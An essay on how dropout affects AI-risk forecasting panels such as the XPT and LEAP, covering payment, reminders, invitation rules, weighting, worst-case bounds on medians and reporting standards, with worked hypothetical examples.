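Higher pay can raise retention but make the final panel less representative of the original one. Suppose a study starts with 100 people who are worried about AI risk and 100 sceptics, and 60 of each stay to the end. The organisers pay more the next time they run it, and 85 of the worried people stay but only 65 of the sceptics, perhaps because sceptics find the questions tedious however much they are paid. Retention has risen from 60% to 75%, but worried people now make up 57% of the final panel instead of half. If they forecast 20% on average and the sceptics 2%, the final average is 12.2%, compared with 11% for the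 original panel.

### What forecasting studies pay for

The XPT's organisers offered recruits between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. They asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks, so someone who worked only the minimum would earn roughly $40 to $280 an hour. They also promised $2,000 each to ten applicants, with better odds for those who answered the application form's forecasting questions accurately. This prize may have attracted applicants, but it didn't reward them for staying in the study.

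The Forecasting Research Institute pays LEAP's panelists by the survey. According to Murphy and colleagues, an expert who completes all 12 surveys in a typical year earns $2,000, or $166.67 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy and, in every wave, for the best written reasons. Human and AI judges score the reasons using criteria that the institute keeps secret so that panelists cannot write to please the judges. Panelists who answer more questions have more chances to win an accuracy prize, and answering never reduces anyone's chance, so panelists have no reason to skip a question because they are unsure of the answer.

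Other organisers pay only people who do most of the work. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* offers $200 for each six months and requires panelists to complete at least 80% of the surveys, which it puts at roughly 15 to 25 projects. If there are 20 surveys, a panelist can miss four without losing money, but missing a fifth could forfeit the whole $200. Panelists close to the limit therefore have a strong reason to continue, but once they pass it they have no financial reason to do so until the next period starts. A fee per survey is less severe, since a LEAP expert who has missed three surveys still earns $166.67 for completing the fourth.

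### Does the money keep people?

LEAP pays its three groups very differently, but their losses between the second and third waves were similar.

| Group | Fee per survey | Median time | Fee per hour | Fall in respondents from wave 2 to wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 | about 5% |
| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 | 3.5% |
| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 | 3.8% |

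The hourly figures are probably a little high, because the survey software stops counting when someone leaves the page, even to look something up.

The best-paid group had the largest loss, but that loss might have been much larger without the fee. The groups differ in much besides pay. Superforecasters tend to like forecasting, and the institute recruited most of its public panel from people who had already stuck with demanding projects lasting several weeks. The institute may also have offered experts more because it expected them to be the hardest to keep.

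The XPT is also hard to interpret. Half of its experts left despite the offer of at least $2,000, but nobody knows how many would have left if offered less. Comparing participants' earnings would not isolate the effect of payment, because the organisers paid more to people who engaged more. Veugelers and colleagues gave their 20 emergency physicians no money or gifts, and all 20 stayed for eight rounds.

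To find out how a payment affects dropout, organisers would have to vary it at random and follow both groups through later rounds. Researchers who run household panels have done experiments of this kind. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, by Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, describes how McGonagle and colleagues varied the incentives, design, timing and frequency of mailings that asked panel members for up-to-date contact details. But confirming an address takes far less effort than spending 44 minutes forecasting AI progress, so even a large effect there would be weak evidence about experts who can earn $2,000 a year. A payment could matter less to a well-paid researcher than to a member of the public, or it could matter as a sign that the organisers value the researcher's time.

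LEAP is large enough for a rough test of whether a completion bonus improves retention. The institute could randomly assign half the experts to receive the present fee and the other half a smaller fee plus a bonus for finishing the year. With about 140 experts in each half, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% retention in one half and about 92% in the other. It could miss smaller effects that might still be worth paying for. The institute should also check whether the two halves differ in the time they spend and in the first-wave forecasts of those who stay, since a bonus could improve retention while leaving a less careful or less varied panel.

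### Questionnaire length and the gap between rounds

The evidence on workload is better, though it comes from health research and is mostly not experimental. Gargon and colleagues found that longer questionnaires tended to get lower response, but their estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the loss per ten extra items runs from 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points, so the effect could be trivial or quite large. Length also doesn't determine response on its own. The longest questionnaire in their review had 148 items, and 259 of the 303 people invited to that round completed it. Another study had only 51 items and got answers from 130 of 261.

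Items in those studies are usually ratings on a short scale and take seconds to answer. A LEAP survey has few questions, but one question may ask for three estimates for each of several years, so time measures the workload of AI panels better than the number of questions does. The institute tells panelists to expect 30 to 40 minutes, and the median expert takes slightly longer. The Pew Research Center aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its American Trends Panel, a large survey panel of the US public. LEAP tries to lighten the work by supplying background information and past data with each question, and by letting panelists drag points on a chart instead of typing numbers.

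Advice on the gap between rounds rests mainly on experience. Ciritel and colleagues recommend keeping the gap short and getting written consent to later rounds in advance. Gargon and colleagues wanted to test the effect of gaps, but the studies they reviewed did not report them well enough. Researchers often don't report how long each round stayed open, either. In the review *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets*, 33 studies gave a clear length for the first round, and 23 of those kept it open for two to four weeks. For the other 45 studies, the length was missing, unclear or not applicable.

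Frequent contact could help or hurt retention. Dutwin and Bilgen (2021), in *The Lifecycle of a Probability Panelist*, studied AmeriSpeak, a nationally representative US panel whose members get about one survey invitation a week. They credit this steady contact with keeping people engaged, and the typical respondent had been a member for three years. But they had no comparison group that received fewer invitations. Wagner and colleagues also list the frequency of waves among the features that researchers have linked to attrition.

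The evidence is clearer on when organisers should act. AmeriSpeak's largest fall in participation came in members' first six months, which Dutwin and Bilgen call the best time to intervene. The number of LEAP respondents also fell much more after the first wave than after the second. An organiser with a limited budget for phone calls should probably spend most of it in the first few rounds.

Choosing whom to call is harder. One AmeriSpeak model was meant to identify the members who would take part least. Of the members it flagged, 46% became very low participants, compared with 43% of all members in the analysis, so the model was barely better than picking names at random. An AI forecasting panel has richer data, such as each person's forecasts and the time they spent on them, but far fewer people to learn a pattern from. Until someone shows that prediction works, contacting everyone who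 is late seems safer than contacting only those who look likely to leave.

### Reminders and personal contact

Veugelers and colleagues attribute their perfect response largely to personal contact. A former chairman of the Dutch society of emergency physicians telephoned each candidate, explained the study and was frank about the time it would take. Before every round the panelists got a message, then a link by email and a text message. The team timed reminders to each person's habits and to national holidays, and sent up to four per round. Three panelists never needed a reminder, but another needed 15 over the eight rounds and would probably have counted as a dropout in a study that sent only one.

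This was a single panel with no comparison group, so the calls and reminders may not be the only reason the physicians stayed. They were also colleagues of the man who called them, and they were setting standards for their own departments. Someone using the same reminders with 300 AI experts in several countries would find it difficult to establish a similar relationship with them.

Personal contact may also affect who stays. If the organiser of an AI panel is known for warning about catastrophe, their call may persuade panelists who share the worry to stay and irritate those who do not. Having a neutral colleague make the calls would reduce this risk. Telling panelists that they need not agree with the majority would also reduce it. Veugelers and colleagues recommend telling them this to keep people from changing their answers out of tiredness.

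Some panelists drop out because the organisers lose track of them. Wagner and colleagues distinguish failing to locate a person from failing to get a reply and from a refusal. The first two are hard to tell apart, because an email to an abandoned address and an email the panelist ignores both go unanswered. AI researchers change employers often, so a work address alone is a poor way to keep in touch with them for three years. Organisers can also ask for a private address, or for the name of someone who will know how to find the panelist.

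In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, the 2018 response rate was 18.5 percentage points higher among people who had named such a contact than among those who had not. By 2022 the gap was 28.1 points. Wagner and colleagues caution that the contacts may not be the cause, because people willing to name one may also be more willing to answer.

In *Reducing Attrition in Phone-based Panel Surveys*, Alrababah, Casalis and colleagues (2025) suggest telling people at the start that the study has several rounds, so that those who don't want this can decline before they answer anything. This turns some later dropouts into early refusals, which are less likely to be mistaken for a change of opinion. They also suggest starting each round with the people who missed the last one, if there is enough staff time to reach everyone else too.

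### Who gets the next invitation

Organisers can invite everyone to each round or only those who answered the previous one. The stricter rule ensures that all the final answers come from people who have seen every round of feedback, but anyone who misses a round cannot return. *Working towards consensus on methods used to elicit participant-reported safety data*, a study of malaria drug trials, applied this rule strictly. Twenty-five researchers completed the first round. Sixteen responded to the second, but one did not finish it, so the organisers invited only the other 15 to the third, and ten answered.

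In the experiment described earlier, Boel and colleagues randomly assigned spinal disease patients and experts to one of the two rules. The participants did not know about the experiment, or that a later invitation might depend on answering the current round.

| | Everyone invited every time | Only the last round's respondents invited |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 110 of 189 (58%) | 122 of 187 (65%) |
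| Round 2 | 105 of 189 (56%) | 95 of 122 (78%) |
| Round 3 | 116 of 189 (61%) | 86 of 95 (91%) |

Each percentage is the share of people invited to that round who completed it. Of everyone originally invited, 46% completed the final round under the strict rule, compared with 61% under the open rule. The strict rule looks better with each round in the per-round percentages because it removes unreliable people from the denominator.

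Boel and colleagues' counts imply that, of the 116 final respondents in the open group, 75 had answered every round, 12 had missed only the second, 13 had joined in the second, and 16 answered only the third. The strict rule would have excluded the last three groups, a total of 41 people, or 35%.

The right to return therefore accounts for only part of the headline gap of 15 percentage points. In the open group, 87 of the 110 people who answered the first round (79%) also answered the last, compared with 86 of 122 (70%) in the strict group. Without the 12 who came back, the open group would have kept 68%. The rest of its advantage came from 29 latecomers, who added opinions to the final round but had no first-round answers for comparison.

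The two groups chose almost the same outcomes. When participants picked the six they thought most important, pain, stiffness and physical functioning ranked highest in both groups. (Boel and colleagues write that the top four were identical, but their table supports only three.) People in the open group changed their choices more. Between the second and third rounds, 22% of them replaced more than two of their six, compared with 7% in the strict group. The open rule might retain people who are less settled or less attentive. But the 22% includes the 12 returners, whose changes Boel and colleagues measured from the first round to the third. If all 12 had replaced more than two, the figure for the rest of the open group would be 11%.

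Newcomers can make retention look better than it is, as in the European AI governance study. *One step at a time. Shaping consensus on research priorities and terminology* reports 84% retention in a study of remote care for muscle and joint pain, based on 160 participants in the first round and 134 in the third. But 194 people took part at some point, so up to 34 of the 134 may have joined after the first round. As few as 63% of the original 160 may have answered the last round, and only 92 people answered all three rounds.

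AI panels have a strong reason to let people return after missing a round. The most sought-after experts are likely to miss one occasionally for a product launch or a conference deadline, and a rule against returning would turn each absence into dropout. Returning is easy in LEAP because most surveys ask new questions. It would be harder in a tournament like the XPT, where a returning participant's team might already have finished the argument.

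Returning panelists also need to see their own last forecasts. Boel and colleagues showed everyone the group's scores, but showed people their own earlier scores only if they had answered the previous round. Someone who comes back after a gap and sees only the group's answer may move towards it because they have no reminder of their own.

### Objections to paying people and requiring work

Payment may keep people in a study after they have stopped trying. A flat fee rewards speed, so an expert who rushes through a LEAP survey in ten minutes earns the equivalent of $1,000 an hour, more than four times the rate of someone who takes the median time. The XPT's organisers tied pay to engagement, but some people who finished still described losing motivation.

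The usual remedy is to pay partly for quality, as LEAP does with its prizes. This probably helps, but someone who forecasts in 2026 about 2030 must wait years for an accuracy prize. Prizes for written reasons avoid this delay. If accuracy prizes go only to the top few forecasters, people also have a reason to give more extreme answers than they believe, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. Even a careless panelist leaves some evidence, such as short completion times, so the organisers can analyse the results with and without that person, whereas they have no later answers to analyse from someone who has dropped out.

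A flat sum may also appeal most to people who earn less for their time. LEAP offers every expert the same fee, from doctoral students to the 12 panelists who have appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The experts who answered the first wave were on average three years younger, and had two years' less experience, than those the institute had set out to represent. These differences fit that concern, but they arose when people decided whether to join, so they do not show that the fee affects who leaves. They also do not show that the fee biases the forecasts, since weighting the answers for age, experience and other factors barely changed LEAP's results.

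Organisers could pay senior people more. But if company researchers expect faster progress than academics do, paying them a higher rate would also bring in more forecasts of fast progress. Setting the rates in advance and weighting the professions equally, as LEAP already does, would reduce this bias. Some experts may care more about other rewards, and Veugelers and colleagues mention the appeal of joining a select group and learning from its discussions.

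A minimum participation rule can remove the busiest panelists, even if they are only slightly less available than the rest. In a hypothetical panel, 20 AI company researchers each have a 70% chance of answering any given survey, and 80 academics each have a 90% chance. If everyone may skip surveys freely, the company researchers give about 16% of the answers to a typical survey. If the organisers instead remove anyone who completes fewer than 16 of the 20 surveys in a period, and each person's absences are independent, about 96% of the academics will stay but only 24% of the company researchers will. The company researchers' share of the panel will fall from 20% to about 6%, although they were willing to answer most of the surveys.

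Without a minimum participation requirement, people can stay on the list for years while contributing almost nothing. This can inflate headcounts, but organisers can avoid the problem by counting only those who answered. If they need a minimum, they can keep it small, for example by requiring a few forecasts that are repeated every year and making the discussion and other questions optional. A busy expert could then miss most of the study and still show whether their view of the central questions had changed.

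## Correcting for dropout and reporting it

Even well-run panels lose people, so organisers must decide whose answers to include in the final figures. Every choice rests on an assumption about how the people who left would have answered. Organisers can't fully test that assumption, but they can often work out how much error it could introduce.

### Five ways to treat the leavers

In a hypothetical panel, 60 academics and 40 AI company researchers estimate the chance that AI will pass some milestone by 2030. In round 1 every academic says 10% and every company researcher says 40%. AI then advances faster than expected, and everyone's estimate rises by 10 percentage points. Five academics and 20 company researchers drop out before the final round, so the organisers never learn the final mean in the first row.

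| Whose answers count | Round 1 mean | Final mean | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, if nobody had left | 22% | 32% | +10 |
| The 75 stayers only | 18% | 28% | +10 |
| Everyone who answered each round | 22% | 28% | +6 |
| Everyone, with leavers' last forecasts carried forward | 22% | 29.5% | +7.5 |
| Stayers, weighted by profession | 22% | 32% | +10 |
| Stayers plus 25 new panelists | 22% | 29% | +7 |

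Counting only the panelists who stayed gives the right change in the forecast here but the wrong level. The level is right only if leavers and stayers hold similar views on average. The change is right under a weaker assumption, that both groups would have changed their forecasts by the same amount. That assumption fails if the leavers had stopped following AI and would have ignored the news. This method can also leave very few people to analyze, as with the seven biorisk experts who answered both of the XPT's pathogen surveys.

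Averaging everyone who answered each round discards no data, and the round 1 figure is correct. But the change between rounds then combines panelists' revisions with changes in who answered. In the example, the loss of company researchers lowers the mean by 4 points while revisions raise it by 10, so the reported mean rises by only 6. The final figure is right only if the panelists who dropped out would have averaged the same in that round as those who stayed.

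Carrying forecasts forward means treating each leaver's last answer as their final one. This keeps the original mix of people but assumes that leavers would not have changed their minds, so it understates any general shift in opinion. It can also hide real agreement. In the earlier panel of twelve, it would keep the interquartile range at 19 points even if the four leavers would have moved towards the rest. Forecasts with a deadline also become outdated. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 would probably lower that number if the event hadn't happened by late 2029.

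Weighting makes some stayers count for more than one person:

weight = 1 ÷ estimated chance of staying

Of the 60 academics, 55 stayed, so each of those 55 gets a weight of 60 ÷ 55, or about 1.09. Half the company researchers stayed, so each who stayed gets a weight of 2. The stayers then represent 60 academics and 40 company researchers again, and their weighted mean is 32%. If organisers had more facts about each person, such as age or time spent on round 1, they would use a statistical model to estimate the chance of staying.

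The method works only if the answers are missing at random, in the sense explained earlier. If the 20 company researchers who left had raised their estimates to 70%, the full panel's mean would be 36%, but the weighted mean would still be 32%.

Weighting also becomes unreliable when few people from a group remain. If only two company researchers had stayed, each would have stood in for 20 people, and together they would have supplied 40% of the panel's total weight. If none had stayed, the organisers would have had nobody from that group to weight. In the XPT, weights of about 1.2 for superforecasters and 2.1 for experts would restore the starting mix of the two groups, but they would not correct for any differences between the experts who left and those who stayed.

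Recruiting new panelists can restore the panel's size but leave its mix of professions skewed. The last row of the table shows the result if the organisers recruit 15 academics and 10 company researchers, the same proportions as in the original panel, and the recruits hold the same current views as others in their profession. The panel still has too few company researchers, because most of the people who dropped out came from that group. Recruiting five academics and 20 company researchers instead would bring the mean to 32%. But newcomers have not read the earlier discussion and may differ from people who joined at the start.

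Organisers could instead begin with more people than they need. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* suggests that some fields may have to invite five to ten times the number of experts they want in each group. This protects against ending up with too few people, but not against losing mostly people who hold one view.

The stayers' figures are usually the best measure of change, and a weighted figure is usually a better estimate of what the original panel thinks now. Organisers should choose the method before they see the final answers, because in a real study the results could differ enough to tempt someone to pick the one they prefer. The final means in the table range from 28% to 32%.

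### How far off could the median be?

Organisers can also calculate the most that dropout could have changed the result, without guessing what the leavers thought. This works well for medians. If p is the share of the panel that is missing, the stayers make up the remaining 1 − p.

If every missing answer were higher than every stayer's, the lower half of the panel would consist entirely of stayers. Those people would be a share 0.5 ÷ (1 − p) of all stayers, so the full panel's median would lie at that point in the stayers' ranking. If every missing answer were lower than every stayer's, the leavers would fill the bottom p of the panel. Only another 0.5 − p would have to come from the stayers to reach the middle. The full median must therefore lie between these two quantiles of the stayers' answers (a quantile of 0.38, for example, is the point with 38% of answers below it):

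lower limit = (0.5 − p) ÷ (1 − p)

upper limit = 0.5 ÷ (1 − p)

For the XPT's superforecasters, p is 17 ÷ 89, or about 0.19, which gives limits of 0.38 and 0.62. The table shows these limits as percentiles, along with those for other groups.

| Group | Missing from the final round | Percentiles of the stayers' answers that contain the full median |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 17 of 89 (19%) | 38th to 62nd |
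| Saeri and colleagues' experts | at most 58 of 272 (21%) | 36th to 64th |
| LEAP experts, wave 8 | at most 135 of 339 (40%) | 17th to 83rd |
| XPT experts | 41 of 80 (51%) | no limit |

The row for the AI risk study by Saeri and colleagues applies only to its question on overall concern, because the experts chose which individual risks to rate. The true limits may be narrower for LEAP and that study, because some people counted as missing may have answered the final round.

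When exactly a third of a panel is missing, the limits on the full panel's median are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the stayers' answers. Many studies already publish this interquartile range, so a reader who knows that a third of the panel left can find the limits. Once half the panel is missing, the stayers' answers no longer limit the median.

These limits are deliberately pessimistic, since the panelists who drop out rarely all fall on one side, but they are still far more useful than the equivalent limits for a mean. If 72 superforecasters averaged 0.4% and the other 17 could have answered anything from 0% to 100%, the mean of all 89 could be anywhere from 0.3% to 19%.

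A confidence interval doesn't show how far dropout could have moved a median. According to *Deep Analysis*, the machine-generated comparison of the two XPT papers, both versions give bootstrapped confidence intervals for their medians. A bootstrap resamples the people who answered, so it measures how much the median could vary with the chance selection of respondents. It cannot include the views of people whose answers are missing. For 72 people, a standard 95% interval for the median runs from about the 38th to the 62nd percentile, so dropout could have moved the superforecasters' median by at most about as much as ordinary sampling uncertainty. For 39 experts, the interval is only a little wider, from about the 34th to the 66th percentile, although dropout could have moved their median much further.

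The same reasoning applies to a consensus rule. If a share p of the panel has dropped out and a share s of the remaining panelists agrees with a statement, the share of the full panel that agrees is between (1 − p) × s and (1 − p) × s + p. When 20% of the panel is missing, at least 87.5% of the remaining panelists must agree to guarantee that the full panel meets a 70% threshold.

### Using the leavers' first forecasts

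The worst-case limits don't use the round 1 answers of the panelists who left. With one extra assumption, those answers can give useful limits even when more than half the panel has left. Here are the forecasts of an invented panel of eleven people, six of whom leave.

| | Round 1 | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Five stayers | 2, 4, 10, 20 and 30% | 2, 3, 8, 20 and 27% |
| Six leavers | 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12% | unknown |

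The median of everyone who answered rises from 4% to 8%, although nobody raised a forecast. Each stayer's final forecast is between 0.75 and 1 times their first one. If the same would have been true of the six leavers, the final median of all eleven panelists would be between 3% and 4%. It would be 3% if all six had cut their forecasts by a quarter, and 4% if all six had kept them. Any mixture of changes within the range gives a result between these two, because raising one person's answer can never lower a median.

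The assumption may be wrong, since people sometimes leave because their view has changed. Organisers can work out how wrong it would have to be for the full median to reach the stayers' 8%. The leaver at 4% would have had to double their forecast, and those at 8% and 12% would have had to stay at 8% or above. This would be surprising, though not impossible, because no stayer raised a forecast.

In a larger panel, organisers should compare each leaver with stayers who started from a similar forecast, to allow for regression to the mean. They could do this for the 41 XPT experts who did not finish, using their first-stage forecasts. The result would depend on the assumption about how leavers would have changed their forecasts, but it would replace a median reported without bounds.

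### What the reporting guidelines require

These calculations are possible only if a study publishes its numbers. Most guidance on what to publish comes from health research. In *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024) drew on ten earlier sets of recommendations for reporting Delphi studies and proposed a new one, DELPHISTAR, intended for all kinds of Delphi study in the health and social sciences. They say that two well-known alternatives, CREDES (Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies) and ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document), do not claim to cover that whole range. CREDES originated in palliative care in 2017, and they cite evidence that it did not fundamentally improve reporting.

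Some training material asks for more detail on dropout than DELPHISTAR does. *Conducting Delphi Studies*, workshop slides for clinicians that name CREDES as their reporting guidance, tells researchers to report how many experts they contacted and how many answered each round. It also asks for the percentage retained between rounds, the percentage who completed every round, and whether the researchers set the consensus threshold before or after analysing the data. One of its examples meets the standard in a single sentence, reporting that 30 of the 34 people who completed the first round of a study on panic attacks completed all three.

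DELPHISTAR has 38 items. It requires researchers to report how many experts were invited to each round and how many took part, the results of every round, the definition of consensus, any departures from the plan, and details of any experts recruited later. It does not require them to explain how they handled dropout.

Niederberger and colleagues chose their items through a three-round Delphi study of their own, in which an item needed support from at least 75% of the experts. In the last round, an item on the handling of refusals and dropouts fell one vote short, with support from 41 of 56 experts (73%). It could have included the number of reminders and an analysis of the people who did not respond. An item asking for a flow chart of the study passed with 42 votes.

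The panel shrank from 91 people to 69 and then to 56. Support for the dropout item would have been 45% of the original panel if all 35 missing experts had opposed it, and 84% if they had all supported it. The guideline's omission of dropout is therefore not good evidence that Delphi experts consider the subject unimportant.

The shrinking panel also judged different items at different stages, because the team removed each item once it had passed. Twenty-one of the 38 items passed when 91 people were voting, 11 when 69 were, and six when 56 were. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* notes that this common practice makes it impossible to check whether agreement on the removed items was stable. The practice also prevents a comparison of all the items using the same group of panelists who stayed.

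Niederberger and colleagues follow their own rules on headcounts. They report the number of panelists in each round, so a reader can calculate that 62% of the first-round panel answered the third. They also disclose that security filters blocked 13% of the 1,072 invitations, so they base their 10% response rate for round 1 on the 934 that could be delivered.

They also compare the panel's makeup in each round and find similar mixes of countries and disciplines. Such comparisons need careful reading. The average number of Delphi studies that the experts had carried out rose from 9.5 in the first round to 17.6 in the second, but this may not mean that less experienced people left. The standard deviation also jumped from 9.2 to 63, which would be impossible for any 69 of the original 91 people if they all gave the same number as before. At least one person must have entered a very different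 number the second time, perhaps by mistake. The medians differ much less, at 6 in the first round and 9 in the second.

### What studies actually report

Researchers report headcounts better than other aspects of dropout. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* found that the number of participants in the first round was missing or unclear in only 4% of its 287 studies, and the number in the last round in 5%. In studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer participants than the first.

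These figures probably make the field look better than it is. The review excluded 194 of the 490 studies in its second screening step because they did not clearly show that they had used a Delphi method or how they had determined consensus. Studies that omit such basic facts may well have kept worse counts of their panelists. The 19% is also a fall in headcount, so it may understate dropout if new panelists joined between rounds.

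The studies reported headcounts much better than other details. They usually did not discuss why people had dropped out, and nearly half (46%) did not make clear why the study ended after a particular round. This matters because researchers who are free to stop at any time could end a study just after a few dissenters leave and an item passes the threshold.

Sometimes researchers collect too little information to report dropout properly. One study quoted in *Conducting Delphi Studies* did not record email addresses with the answers, to keep its panelists anonymous. In round 2 the researchers had to ask people whether they had taken part in round 1, and they could not identify those who had not returned. With data like this, researchers can average all the answers in each round, but they cannot track the people who stayed, carry forecasts forward or look up the earlier answers of those who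 left. A unique code for each panelist would have avoided this problem.

### The reporting record of the XPT and LEAP

The XPT's organisers disclosed their overall dropout from the start. According to *Deep Analysis*, their 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, gave the 34% figure and discussed why people had left and how a future tournament could keep more of them.

The following summer The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research, issued two reviews of the report: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on 29 July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on 1 August. *Deep Analysis* quotes a question from the summary of these evaluations: "Did they adequately consider the potential for attrition bias?" The question expresses a concern about dropout without claiming that it biased the results, and *Deep Analysis* does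 not show which reviewer, if either, raised that concern.

*Deep Analysis* concludes that the 2025 journal article by Karger and colleagues contains less about dropout than the 2023 report and adds no formal analysis of attrition bias. The article's discussion of dropout is limited to the footnote with the numbers of finishers, where Karger and colleagues add that they include dropouts' data "in relevant analyses".

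*Deep Analysis* treats this as a failure to respond to the reviewers, which may be unfair. It says the journal accepted the article in about November 2024, three months after the evaluations, so the article may already have been under review. The footnote is also more useful than the 34% figure in one respect, because it separates the two groups. But "relevant analyses" doesn't specify which results include the people who dropped out, and that affects how to interpret any change between the first and last stages.

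LEAP's record is harder to sum up because the study is still running and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes each wave separately. Neither project is a standard Delphi study, so they don't have to follow these guidelines, but the guidelines are still a reasonable test of whether readers can tell which panelists dropped out.

| What readers need | XPT | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| People invited or considered | More than 500 expressions of interest, screened for expertise | About 4,000 listed experts, plus referrals |
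| Numbers taking part | Start and finish, for experts and superforecasters | Full counts for wave 2; percentage falls for wave 3; only medians in several later announcements |
| Share who completed every round | 66% overall; 81% of superforecasters and 49% of experts | No published figure |
| Results for the same people over time | Yes, for the pathogen questions | Yes, for the question repeated in wave 8 |
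| Leavers' first forecasts compared with stayers' | No published comparison, but anonymised data are online | No published comparison |
| Consensus rule | None, because the results are medians | More than half of panelists for the AGI question, without specifying who will vote |

The XPT makes it easier than LEAP does to see how many people in each main group finished, but LEAP has made better use of matched answers, at least for the one question it repeated.

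DELPHISTAR has no item on dropout analysis, so it would not have prompted either project to compare leavers with stayers. Its panel also did not reach agreement on requiring researchers to say whether their data are available, although 61% were in favour. The XPT's organisers did more than the guideline requires by putting their data online, which probably helps a sceptical reader more than another paragraph about attrition would.

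### A minimal report

A study could report dropout adequately in a few lines. The right-hand column uses the invented panel of eleven.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of people who answered each round, by group | 11 in round 1 and 5 in the final round |
| Leavers' and stayers' round 1 medians | 3% for leavers and 10% for stayers |
| Stayers' results in both rounds | Median fell from 10% to 8% |
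| Consensus rule, with the date of the decision | 70% of answers within 5 points of the median; set before round 1 |

The middle two rows show that the panelists who remained had started with higher forecasts and then lowered them slightly. Without those rows, readers would see only that the median rose from 4% to 8%.

A study should report dropout counts separately for groups that might disagree, such as AI company staff and academics, because a single total can hide a loss from one side, as the XPT's 34% did. It should also separately count people who skipped a round and people who joined late. If panelists could leave questions blank, the study should report how many people answered alongside each median. A long study like LEAP could keep all these counts in one table and update it after each wave.

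Publishing leavers' forecasts could identify people in a small group. If only two nuclear experts left a panel, their median would reveal a lot about what each had said. The organisers could merge small groups or publish only the difference between the stayers' median and the whole group's, though even this can reveal too much when the group is tiny. They can still make the full comparison privately and report whether it changes any conclusion.

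The consensus rule should specify whose answers count as well as the percentage required. Organisers could decide before round 1 that an item passes only if it reaches the threshold both among panelists who answer the final round and when the last answers of those who dropped out are included. The second test is strict, because some of those who left might have later joined the majority. But if an item passes both tests, its consensus does not depend on dissenters having left. An item that passes only the first can be reported as agreed among the panelists who stayed.
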